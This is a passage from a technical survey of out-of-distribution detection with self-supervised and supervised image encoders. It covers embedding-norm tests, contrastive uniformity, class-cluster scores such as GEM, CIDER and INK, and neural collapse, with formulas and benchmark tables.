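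A two-sided norm test would avoid the reversal but lose some power, because it also flags ordinary images with long embeddings. Suppose the embedding norms of ordinary and unfamiliar images were both normally distributed with the same spread, and the ordinary norms were centred on $\sqrt d$. A one-sided AUROC of $p$ would then become $p^2+(1-p)^2$ in the two-sided test. For chest X-rays, it would fall from 0.82 to 0.70.

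Under the same assumption, the one-sided test would catch only about 36% of chest X-rays at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary photographs, an FPR95 of about 64%. Das and Chaudhari report only AUROC, so the true figure may differ.

The test missed mild blur because training blurred half of the views by up to 2 pixels, which made the encoder insensitive to it. The test also missed a halving of contrast, which is slightly more than the variation of up to about 40% used in training.

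The derivation involving view disagreement applies only to images that the encoder trains on. The loss does not determine the embedding norm of an unfamiliar image such as an X-ray, so the AUROC figures are the only evidence that the pattern holds for such images. The norm also reflects ambiguity among familiar images. A linear classifier's accuracy was 76.7% on all the validation photographs and 91.8% on the tenth with the longest embeddings. The norm is therefore useful as a measure of confidence, but an OOD detector based on it will also flag ordinary photographs in which the object is small or partly hidden.

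Das and Chaudhari don't report the false-alarm rate on real photographs for thresholds taken from the chi distribution. This rate can't be inferred from AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every norm doubled. They chose one of PolarReg's settings to bring the mean norm close to $\sqrt d$, but the false-alarm rate also depends on the spread of the norms. If the norms were roughly normal with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.7, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would flag about 12% of ordinary images. In addition, the penalty is applied to cropped and distorted views during training, and the norms of intact new photographs may follow a somewhat different distribution.

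The PolarReg experiments don't compare the norm with other scores on the same encoder. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours would have been easy to compute, and both use the direction of the embedding, which the norm test ignores. The experiments also don't apply the norm test to an encoder trained with SIGReg, whose norms also fell as views disagreed more. Such an encoder might have detected the same images, using a threshold set from some held-out photographs. The results show that short norms carry useful information, but not that PolarReg's control over the distribution of norms improves detection.

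### Variational joint embedding

Oji and Fieguth (2026), in *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes*, return to the VAE's penalty on each input, without the decoder. A small second network takes the embedding $u$ of one view and produces the mean $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian. The loss measures how well a sample from this Gaussian predicts the embedding of the other view, and adds the Gaussian's KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. The penalty doesn't force the aggregate distribution over all inputs to be Gaussian.

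The prediction error has separate terms for direction and norm, so a difference in norm can't hide an error in direction. Both terms use a Student-t distribution, whose heavy tails limit the influence of large errors. When Oji and Fieguth made the error distribution nearly Gaussian, training often collapsed, and the resulting detector had an AUROC of about 0.50.

At test time the detector has one image and one embedding. It computes $\mu$ from $u$ and scores how badly $\mu$ predicts the same $u$:

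$$S(x) = \ell_{\text{dir}}\!\left(\frac{u}{\|u\|},\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|};\,\sigma^2\right) + \ell_{\text{norm}}\bigl(\|u\|-\|\mu\|\bigr).$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the second network passes the 512 embedding entries through layers of 128 units, so the score resembles a reconstruction error measured on the embedding instead of the pixels. The table gives average AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark's test sets for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet serve as near-OOD data.

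| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, direction and norm | 0.882 | 0.965 |
| Prediction error, direction only | 0.883 | 0.966 |
| Total variance | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| KL from the prior, low values flagged | 0.853 | 0.826 |

The norm term doesn't improve detection here. This doesn't contradict Das and Chaudhari's results, because the term compares the norms of $u$ and $\mu$ and doesn't measure the length of the embedding itself.

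The KL score works only if *low* values are flagged as OOD, so unfamiliar images must lie closer to the prior than familiar ones. (Oji and Fieguth write in one sentence that OOD images have a higher KL, which contradicts the sign of their score.) Flagging high KL, as the usual VAE score does, would give an AUROC of about 0.15 on near-OOD data and 0.17 on far-OOD data. PolarReg shows the same reversal with a different encoder, training loss and test images.

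The prior mainly kept training stable. Without the KL penalty, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 56% to an average of 33% because some runs collapsed. The best detection score measures how well the second network predicts the direction and doesn't use the prior's density.

Averaged over near- and far-OOD data, the prediction error reached 0.924, against 0.918 for nearest neighbours. Oji and Fieguth took the nearest-neighbour result from the OpenOOD benchmark, which used classifiers trained with labels, so the two results differ in both the encoder and the score. They did not run nearest neighbours on their own embeddings, which would have shown whether the prediction error detects OOD data that distance to the training data misses. Among methods trained without labels, their method did better than VI-SimSiam, an earlier probabilistic method that averaged 0.830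 when they reproduced it. Their method did slightly worse than CSI, a contrastive method designed for detection, scoring 0.881 against CSI's 0.892 on CIFAR-100 and 0.989 against 0.998 on house numbers.

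## Spreading embeddings uniformly over a sphere

An isotropic Gaussian in many dimensions is nearly a uniform distribution on a sphere, apart from a small variation in the norm. Many encoders remove the norm by dividing each embedding by its length, which places it on the unit sphere, and training spreads the embeddings of different inputs over that sphere. *Contrastive* training worked this way years before LeJEPA and PolarReg used Gaussian targets. It needs neither labels nor a decoder, and it produced some of the best label-free detectors of 2020 and 2021. This success seems odd at first, because under a uniform distribution no point on the sphere is less likely than any other.

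### Alignment and uniformity

Contrastive training compares two views of one image with views of $M$ other training images. Let $u$ and $u^+$ be the unit-length embeddings of the two views and $u_i^-$ those of the other images. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{u^\top u^+/\tau}}{e^{u^\top u^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{u^\top u_i^-/\tau}},$$

where the *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the two views point in the same direction and the other images point elsewhere.

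Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss rewards when $M$ is very large. After subtracting $\log M$, it tends to

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\bigl[u^\top u^+\bigr]+\mathbb E_u\Bigl[\log \mathbb E_{v}\, e^{u^\top v/\tau}\Bigr],$$

where $v$ is the embedding of another random input. The first term is lowest exactly when all views of an image share one embedding. The second is lowest when the embeddings are uniform over the sphere, provided some encoder can achieve that. Wang and Isola call these properties *alignment* and *uniformity* and give each its own loss:

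$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb E\,\|u-u^+\|^\alpha,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}=\log \mathbb E\, e^{-t\|u-v\|^2},$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $t$. If every input has the same embedding, the uniformity loss is 0. For a uniform distribution in 128 dimensions with $t$ = 2, it is about −3.94, and no other distribution does as well. A simpler penalty would not have this property. The average inner product between pairs, for example, is already at its minimum when half of the embeddings sit at one pole and half at the opposite pole. Encoders trained on the two losses alone were about as good as contrastive ones, or better.

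A real encoder can't satisfy both losses perfectly. Perfect alignment maps each training image to a single point, and a finite number of points can't fill a sphere. Perfect uniformity is also impossible if the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has.

### Arguments for a uniform target

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) argue that the uniform distribution on a sphere is a better target than LeJEPA's Gaussian. Like Balestriero and LeCun, they look for the distribution that minimizes a later predictor's bias on the worst possible task. For a predictor that averages the labels of nearby embeddings, they prove that the uniform distribution is optimal on any closed surface, such as a sphere. The uniform sphere is also optimal for kernel ridge regression with the kernel $e^{\kappa u^\top v}$. Linear predictors need only equal variance in all directions, which the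 uniform sphere provides.

Nicollier and colleagues object to the Gaussian because it biases such averages. Its density falls with distance from the origin, so most of an embedding's neighbours lie on the side nearer the origin, whereas on a uniform sphere they surround it evenly. They prove that for any smooth density over unbounded space, the leading term of the worst-case bias diverges as the dataset grows. Balestriero and LeCun reached the opposite conclusion about Gaussians from different assumptions. The disagreement depends on which tasks are considered possible, and the SPHERE-JEPA proof lets the tasks vary more steeply as the dataset grows.

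The training method scales every embedding to length 1, then applies LeJEPA's random projections. It compares the distribution of each projection with $C_d(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, the density of one coordinate of a uniformly distributed point on the sphere. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent with frozen encoders.

| Training data and encoder | Neighbours, Gaussian | Neighbours, sphere | Linear, Gaussian | Linear, sphere |
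|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B | 50.4 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 67.4 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Galaxy10, ResNet-50 | 70.6 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.1 |

The theory predicts the greatest benefit for nearest-neighbour prediction, but the sphere did better in only one of four comparisons. It was much better at retrieving other views of the same synthetic texture, with a mean average precision of 91.8%, compared with 85.5% for the other method. One reason for the weak link between theory and results may be that both methods apply their target to the output of a small extra network, the *projection head*, while the accuracies are measured on the encoder's embeddings before that head.

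Four months later, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, argued that the target should match the geometry of the variables that generate the data, so no single target is best for everything. The position of a robot that slides along two rails might follow a Gaussian in the plane, the direction from which a camera views an object lies on a sphere, and the two joint angles of an arm lie on a torus. They trained encoders on rendered images of all three and measured how much of the variance in the true variables a linear predictor could recover. With the matching target, it recovered at least 99%, although only five of ten runs succeeded for the arm. With a Gaussian target, it recovered 67% for the viewing direction and 49% for the arm.

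Both papers are about prediction and the recovery of hidden variables, and neither includes OOD detection in its main experiments. They also offer little guidance for a collection of photographs, because nobody knows its hidden variables.

### Why a uniform target can't rank inputs

The unit sphere in $d$ dimensions has surface area $A_d = 2\pi^{d/2}/\Gamma(d/2)$, so the uniform density is

$$p(u)=\frac{1}{A_d}\quad\text{for every } u .$$

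A score based on the uniform density gives every input the same value, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the OOD data are. A typicality test also fails, because the log-density at each point equals the average. Mahalanobis distance fails too. The uniform distribution has mean zero and covariance $I/d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the squared distance is $u^\top(dI)\,u = d$ for every unit vector $u$.

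Distance to the training embeddings also fails as a detector if the embeddings exactly match the uniform distribution. If the training embeddings are independent draws from that distribution, the distance from a new embedding to its *k*-th neighbour has the same distribution wherever the new embedding lies. Averaged over possible training sets, an unfamiliar image is then no farther from its neighbours than a new ordinary one. Neighbour distance can work only because real embeddings are not uniform, which leaves some regions emptier than others.

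Contrastive training also works directly against density scores. Wang and Isola note that averaging $e^{u^\top v/\tau}$ over the training embeddings $v$ gives a kernel density estimate at $u$, up to a constant. The second term of their limit is therefore the average log-density of the training embeddings, which training minimizes.

A detector can still use information that the uniform target doesn't control. A vector's norm before normalization may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The embeddings of different views of an unfamiliar image may also be farther apart, since training aligned only the views of training images. A detector can also use the embeddings from before the projection head, which training doesn't directly push to be uniform.

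### Detectors built on contrastive encoders

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, trained a ResNet-50 contrastively without labels, then discarded the head and used the embedding before it. They scaled the embeddings to length 1 and computed the Mahalanobis distance under a single Gaussian. Splitting the data into several clusters made the results worse. The table compares this method's AUROC with that of a network trained on class labels for the same time and also scored by Mahalanobis distance.

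| Training data → OOD data | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.553 |
| ImageNet → textures | 0.954 | 0.851 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 0.452 | 0.755 |

On the first pair, a variational autoencoder scored 0.024, so contrastive training was a large improvement over earlier label-free methods. The contrastive detector was much weaker on two near-OOD pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against ImageNet-O. It did worse than chance on ImageNet-O, which contains hard photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

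These results depend on the embeddings being spread unevenly, since a perfectly uniform embedding would have made every Mahalanobis distance equal. Using CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Sehwag and colleagues looked at each direction separately and found that the directions with the largest variance separated the two sets least. Ren and colleagues later found the reverse for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Which directions matter evidently depends on how the encoder was trained and on the data.

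Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, kept the head and used the norm of its output. If $z$ is the head's output before normalisation and $z_m$ are the outputs for the training images, their basic score, with the sign set so that high values mean unusual, is

$$S(x)=-\,\|z\|\,\max_m \frac{z^\top z_m}{\|z\|\,\|z_m\|}.$$

An input looks ordinary if its vector is long and points in almost the same direction as some training vector. It is surprising that length is informative, because the contrastive loss doesn't depend on it. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to align views. If the vectors of two views are 1 unit apart, the angle between them is 29° when both have length 2 but only 6° when both have length 10. Training lengthens the vectors of the training images, and unfamiliar images end up with shorter ones. Das and Chaudhari later found the same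 with PolarReg.

They measured the two factors separately in *one-class* tests, where the network trains on a single class and all other classes count as OOD. The table gives AUROC averaged over the choice of training class.

| Dataset | Similarity only | Norm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.866 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| ImageNet-30 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.893 |

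The norm, which normalisation discards, was the better score on all three datasets. How much the norm varied between views of the same image also worked as a score, but less well.

The larger change in CSI was in the training. Standard contrastive training reached an AUROC of 0.879 on one-class CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues rotated each image by 90°, 180° and 270°, treated the rotated copies as *different* images to push away, and also trained the network to recognise the rotation. With scores that use both changes, AUROC rose to 0.943. When they instead treated rotated copies as further views of the same image, it fell to 0.765. Rotated copies stand in for unfamiliar inputs and take up room on the sphere that ordinary images would otherwise fill. This requires rotation to make an image unusual. On textures, which have no natural upright position, rotation made detection worse, and adding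 noise worked better. The full score also takes a lot of computation, because it averages over 40 random views at each of four rotations, or 160 passes through the network per image.

If class labels are available, contrastive training can be combined with a density for each class. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) gives a toy example with two classes that differ only in their first coordinate. A classifier can ignore the second coordinate and so fail to detect points that are unusual only in that coordinate. Adding a contrastive loss made the encoder keep both coordinates, and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 1.00.

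For images, they trained contrastively first and then added the classification loss. They also used *label smoothing*, which trains the classifier to be slightly less than fully confident and so makes each class's cluster tighter. They fit a separate Gaussian to each class and score an input by its highest log-density under any of them. Their experiment tests each component alone.

| Training | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → house numbers |
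|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| With label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| With contrastive training | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
| With both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Label smoothing helped about as much as contrastive training and takes far less compute. Combining the two worked best, which fits the idea that detection needs an encoder that keeps details distinct and classes compact enough for a Gaussian to describe. Even the best encoder failed on inputs close to a known class. Among its worst mistakes, it accepted pickup trucks and buses as CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks. These results were strong in 2020, but the large DINOv3 encoder has since reached 0.943 on the hardest of the three pairs without training on CIFAR.

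### The case for compact embeddings

Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, argue that uniformity harms detection. They trained SimCLR, the standard contrastive method, on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of passes through the data. Detection peaked within a few hundred passes and then got much worse. Meanwhile, a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings stayed almost as accurate as before, so the encoder had not lost the information that separates the classes. What changed was the shape of the cloud. To measure it, they fitted a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian, with density

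$$p(u)=C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top u},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ the concentration. At $\kappa$ = 0 the distribution is uniform. As training went on, $\kappa$ fell steadily along with detection.

To remedy this, they scale the embedding to length 1 before the projection head, in addition to the usual scaling after it. This kept the embeddings more concentrated and removed most of the decline. They also applied it to SimSiam, a method that pulls views together without pushing other images away, and added another scaling step after the head. The table gives one-class AUROC with clean training data and with training data containing 10% outliers.

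| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, polluted | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.863 | 0.656 | 0.946 | 0.465 |
| SimCLR, rescaled | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.949 | 0.531 |
| SimSiam | 0.895 | 0.832 | 0.959 | 0.630 |
| SimSiam, rescaled | 0.917 | 0.863 | 0.950 | 0.753 |
| SimCLR, rescaled, with rotated copies pushed away | 0.929 | 0.839 | 0.957 | 0.809 |

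Compactness matters most with polluted data. A contrastive loss pushes every image away from the others, including hidden outliers, so these outliers end up scattered over the sphere and new outliers may land near them. The gains are small on clean data, and rescaling slightly hurt SimSiam on Fashion-MNIST. The extra scaling steps probably also make training more stable, which could explain some of the gains. They raised SimSiam's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.78 to 0.93 when it trained on batches of 32 images, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 with batches of 512.

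Yousef and colleagues also found a case where training from scratch worked much better than reusing a large encoder. When the task was to tell one digit from the others in photographs of house numbers, networks pretrained on other images scored 0.61 to 0.70, while the rescaled SimSiam scored 0.949.

The conflict with the earlier results comes mostly from what counts as ordinary data. If the training data come from a single class, training can lower the contrastive loss only by exaggerating small differences within that class, until the embeddings cover the sphere. Sehwag and colleagues met the same problem, so for their one-class tests they added a penalty that pulls embeddings towards the batch mean. When they trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they saw no such decline over 500 passes, and the label-free encoder caught up with the supervised one in the second half of training. With varied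 data, the encoder can spread embeddings according to real differences between images, and similar images still form clusters with gaps between them.

Compact embeddings help only if unfamiliar inputs fall outside the compact region. The encoder doesn't place unfamiliar inputs in random directions. If it did, they would almost never fall inside the region, because in 128 dimensions a cap that reaches 60° from its centre covers only about a billionth of the sphere. Yousef and colleagues found that the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs were also concentrated early in training and spread out later. An encoder that maps every input to one point has perfectly compact embeddings, but they can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. A compactness penalty therefore needs something that keeps different inputs apart, such as rotated copies or, in the work of Winkens and colleagues, class labels.

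## Giving each class its own cluster

Training with class labels can gather each class into its own cluster and leave gaps between the clusters for unfamiliar inputs. A single Gaussian covers those gaps, as it did with the two clumps of mugs, even if the classes are farther apart.

Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, with cats centred at −2 and dogs at +2, each with variance 1, and a fox has the embedding 0. A mixture with one Gaussian per class gives the fox a log-density 1.3 nats lower than at the class centres, or 7.3 nats lower if the centres move to −4 and +4. In both cases, a single Gaussian fitted to both classes gives the fox the highest density of any point.

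### The GEM score and its guarantee

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a mixture score for ordinary classifiers. Their *GEM* score (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement) is the Gaussian mixture score for the special case in which all $C$ classes are equally common and share one covariance. With $D_c(u)$ as the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and the sign set so that high values mean unusual, it is, up to a constant,

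$$S_{\text{GEM}}(u) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 D_c(u)\right).$$

If the embeddings follow this mixture, thresholding the score is the same as thresholding the true density, which Morteza and Li define as the ideal detector. The plain Mahalanobis score lacks this guarantee because it uses only the distance to the nearest class.

In practice the two scores hardly differ, because the nearest class contributes most of the sum. GEM and half the Mahalanobis score are always within $\log C$ of each other, which is 4.6 nats for 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 57.03% with GEM and 57.01% with Mahalanobis distance.

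The assumption that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance fails in real networks. A statistical test by Sun and colleagues rejected normality, and Müller and Hein found that spread differs greatly between classes. Where the assumption fails, GEM no longer follows the true density of the embeddings.

Morteza and Li also simulated data that satisfy the assumption, and detection got worse with more dimensions and with more classes. They placed the class centres 10 standard deviations from the origin in perpendicular directions and centred the OOD data at the origin. In 512 dimensions, an ordinary input's squared distance to its own class centre averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An OOD input's squared distance to any one class centre averages 612. But the score depends mostly on the nearest class, and with more classes, one is more likely to be close by chance. The average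 squared distance to the nearest centre is about 581 with ten classes and 562 with a hundred. The margin over ordinary inputs therefore shrinks from 69 to 50, or about 1.6 standard deviations, though wider gaps between classes would restore it.

### Training Gaussian classes to lie far apart

In *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection*, Dinari and Freifeld (2022) argue that class embeddings are often far from Gaussian and that many OOD inputs fall well inside the Gaussians fitted to known classes. They therefore use an existing network to train a new embedding in which each class is a nearly isotropic Gaussian, far from the other classes and from the origin.

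Their training combines three losses. A KL loss, as in a VAE, shapes the Gaussians. A *triplet loss* compares an input's embedding $u$ with $u^+$, from the same class, and $u^-$, from another. Its standard form is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \|u-u^+\|^2-\|u-u^-\|^2+m\bigr),$$

which is zero once the other class is farther away by the margin $m$. A new distancing loss pushes whole classes apart.

This leaves the region around the origin free for unfamiliar inputs. In many dimensions, it works only if the class centres are very far from the origin. If a class has variance 1 in every direction, its typical members lie about $\sqrt d$ from its centre. An embedding at the origin has a lower density than they do only if the centre is more than $\sqrt d$ away, which is 16 for *d* = 256. The method also works only if unfamiliar inputs land near the origin. Unfamiliar images did have shorter embeddings in the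 experiments with CSI and PolarReg, but Müller and Hein showed that this isn't true of encoders in general.

Dinari and Freifeld report state-of-the-art results on popular benchmarks without using OOD data for training or tuning. But their score also weights the class likelihoods by reconstruction error, so the clusters may not account for all of the gain.

### Clusters on the sphere

On the unit sphere, a mixture can give each class its own von Mises–Fisher distribution. Class $c$ then has a mean direction $\mu_c$, called its *prototype*, and the density $p(u\mid c)=Z_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_c^\top u}$, where $Z_d(\kappa)$ is the normalising constant and all classes share the concentration $\kappa$. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, train an encoder towards such a mixture with a method called CIDER. With $\tau=1/\kappa$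 and $c(i)$ the class of image $i$, its *compactness loss* is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\mu_{c(i)}^\top u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\mu_j^\top u_i/\tau}}.$$

This is the usual classification loss, applied to the probability of the correct class under the mixture. The *dispersion loss* pushes the prototypes apart:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dis}}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\frac1{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}.$$

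Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{dis}}+2\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$. Each prototype is a running average of its class's embeddings, rescaled to length 1. At test time, CIDER uses the nearest-neighbour distance rather than the density its embeddings were trained to fit.

Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use the density itself. Their method, *intrinsic likelihood* (INK), trains with the compactness loss alone and scores an input by

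$$S_{\text{INK}}(u)=-\tau\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{\mu_c^\top u/\tau}.$$

When the classes are equally common, the mixture density is $p(u)=\frac{Z_d(\kappa)}{C}\sum_c e^{\mu_c^\top u/\tau}$, so $S_{\text{INK}}(u)$ equals $-\tau\log p(u)$ plus a constant. If some classes are more common, each term in the sum is weighted by its class's share.

As an example, we can compute the losses and the score for two classes, cats and dogs, with $\tau$ = 0.1. Suppose an ordinary dog's embedding lies 25° from the dog prototype, in a direction perpendicular to both prototypes, and a fox's embedding lies halfway between the two prototypes.

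| | Prototypes 60° apart | Prototypes 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness loss for the dog | 0.011 | 0.000001 |
| Dispersion loss | 5 | −5 |
| INK score of the dog | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| INK score of the fox | −0.94 | −0.57 |

When the class prototypes are 60° apart, the fox looks more ordinary than the dog. The classifier already gives the dog a 99% probability of being a dog, so moving the classes further apart would barely reduce the compactness loss. The dispersion loss still pushes them apart. At 120°, the dog's score is unchanged and the fox stands out clearly. The wider gap helps only if the fox lands between the classes. If the encoder puts it beside the dog prototype, widening the gap makes no difference.

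The INK score is an exact log-density only under the assumed mixture, and training doesn't make the embeddings follow that mixture. The compactness loss is low when the right class has a high probability given the embedding, which clusters of many widths can achieve. With $\tau$ = 0.1, the assumed mixture has $\kappa$ = 10. In 128 dimensions, members of a von Mises–Fisher cluster with that concentration lie about 86° from its centre. CIDER's embeddings of CIFAR-10 test images lay about 21° from their prototypes, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of roughly 900. The score may still rank inputs well, because for tight, well-separated clusters it depends mainly on the angle to the nearest prototype.

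### What the spherical clusters achieved

Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with *supervised contrastive* training, which pulls together all images of a class without using prototypes. On CIFAR-100, CIDER reduced average FPR95 from 60% to 47% with the nearest-neighbour score and from 67% to 44% with Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 fell with both scores, so the gain comes from the training.

Ming and colleagues give the dispersion loss too much credit. Adding it to the compactness loss raised average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.877, but the results differ widely between test sets.

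| OOD data | Compactness only | Compactness and dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.858 | 0.963 |
| House numbers | 0.913 | 0.952 |
| Textures | 0.872 | 0.904 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.845 | 0.830 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.796 | 0.734 |

Without LSUN, the average would have fallen slightly. Classification accuracy was about 75% either way, so a classifier's accuracy does not show whether its classes are far enough apart for detection.

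Burapacheep and Li compared INK with three alternatives on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50. ASH is a post-hoc method that removes small activations from an ordinary classifier and rescales the rest. They used NINCO as near-OOD data.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | NINCO FPR95 | NINCO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, ASH | 19.5% | 0.945 | 53.0% | 0.834 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 21.9% | 0.925 | 53.4% | 0.842 |
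| CIDER, nearest neighbours | 24.2% | 0.920 | 57.4% | 0.824 |
| INK | 15.3% | 0.968 | 48.2% | 0.864 |

INK did best on every measure. It also scores an embedding in 0.27 microseconds, against 336 microseconds for a search through all the ImageNet training embeddings, because it compares the embedding with only 1,000 prototypes. But INK and CIDER differ in both the training loss and the score, and the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to INK's better results.

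CIDER did worse than supervised contrastive training here when both used the same kind of score. One possible reason is that dispersion can add little separation between a thousand classes. When $C$ directions are spread as far apart as possible, the angle between any two has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. This angle is 180° for two classes, 96° for ten and 90.06° for a thousand. Random directions in many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

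### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers tend to form such clusters without any extra loss. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. It appears when training continues after the network has classified all its training data correctly. Let $\mu_c$ now be the mean embedding of class $c$, before any rescaling, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, list four properties:

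1. The spread within each class shrinks towards zero.
2. The centred means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's centred mean.
4. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The second property describes a *simplex*, in which three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. This arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, and with enough dimensions it also minimises CIDER's dispersion loss. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites later theory showing that neural collapse minimises the ordinary classification loss under mild conditions. An explicit clustering loss therefore pushes the encoder towards an arrangement that ordinary training already approaches.

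Networks in practice stop well short of complete collapse. Ming and colleagues found that the average angle between class prototypes on CIFAR-10 test images was 67° after ordinary training, 76° after supervised contrastive training and 88° with CIDER, compared with the ideal 96°. (They measured angles from the origin rather than the overall mean, so an offset shared by all classes may explain part of the shortfall.) The classes became only slightly tighter, with average angles between test images and their own prototype of 25°, 22° and 21° for the same three methods.

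If ordinary classifiers already have much of this structure, a better score can make use of it without retraining. *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon's post-hoc score from May 2026, starts from the distances to *all* the classes. An ordinary input is close to one class and about equally far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. An OOD input tends to lie far from every class, with no clear favourite. Under complete collapse, with a distance $K$ between any two class means, an ordinary input has one squared distance of 0 and $C-1$ of $K^2$. Their variance is

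$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2},$$

whereas an input equally far from all classes has a variance of zero. MahaVar rescales embeddings to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does, and computes

$$S(u)=\min_c D_c(u)-\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\bigl[D_c(u)\bigr].$$

The variance alone is a poor detector, with an average AUROC of 0.60 on ImageNet. Every $D_c(u)$ contains the same term $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$, which cancels out of the variance, as it does out of a softmax classifier's probabilities. The variance therefore doesn't measure how far an input lies from all the classes together. The nearest-class distance keeps that term, and the two work better together. The first three rows below are averages over all OOD sets for each training set, and the ImageNet row also averages over three networks.

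| Training data | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MahaVar | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.6% | 45.6% | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 68.0% | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet | 47.4% | 44.7% | 0.878 | 0.886 |

The improvement over Mahalanobis++ is consistent but modest, and $\alpha$ needs tuning on a separate set of OOD images. The size of the improvement depends on the number of entries in the embedding, as neural collapse predicts. AUROC rose by about 1.2 percentage points on the two ImageNet networks whose embeddings have more entries than there are classes. It rose by only 0.3 points on ViT-B, whose 768 entries are too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes.

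Kim and Yoon also prove that ordinary inputs have a higher variance than OOD inputs, but only under a condition that becomes very strict with many classes. Even if every class has collapsed to a point on the unit sphere, the OOD embedding's cosine with each class mean must be smaller in absolute value than $1/\sqrt{C-1}$. This limit is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand, so with a thousand classes the embedding must lie within two degrees of perpendicular to every class mean. The experiments support the score better than this theorem does.

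Tighter clusters can even harm detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls embeddings towards their class centres, made OOD detection worse. Its best results came from rescaling embeddings to length 1 and measuring Mahalanobis distance at several layers, with no compactness penalty. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failures on simple geometric images to neural collapse. Neural collapse squeezes the embeddings into the few directions that separate the classes, which can lose information that detection needs.

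Papers even differ on what an experiment by Haas and colleagues (2022) showed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites it as showing that rescaling embeddings to length 1 brings on collapse early and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as showing that collapse harms detection and that rescaling partly repairs the damage. Rescaling helps in both accounts, but they differ on whether collapse contributes to the improvement.

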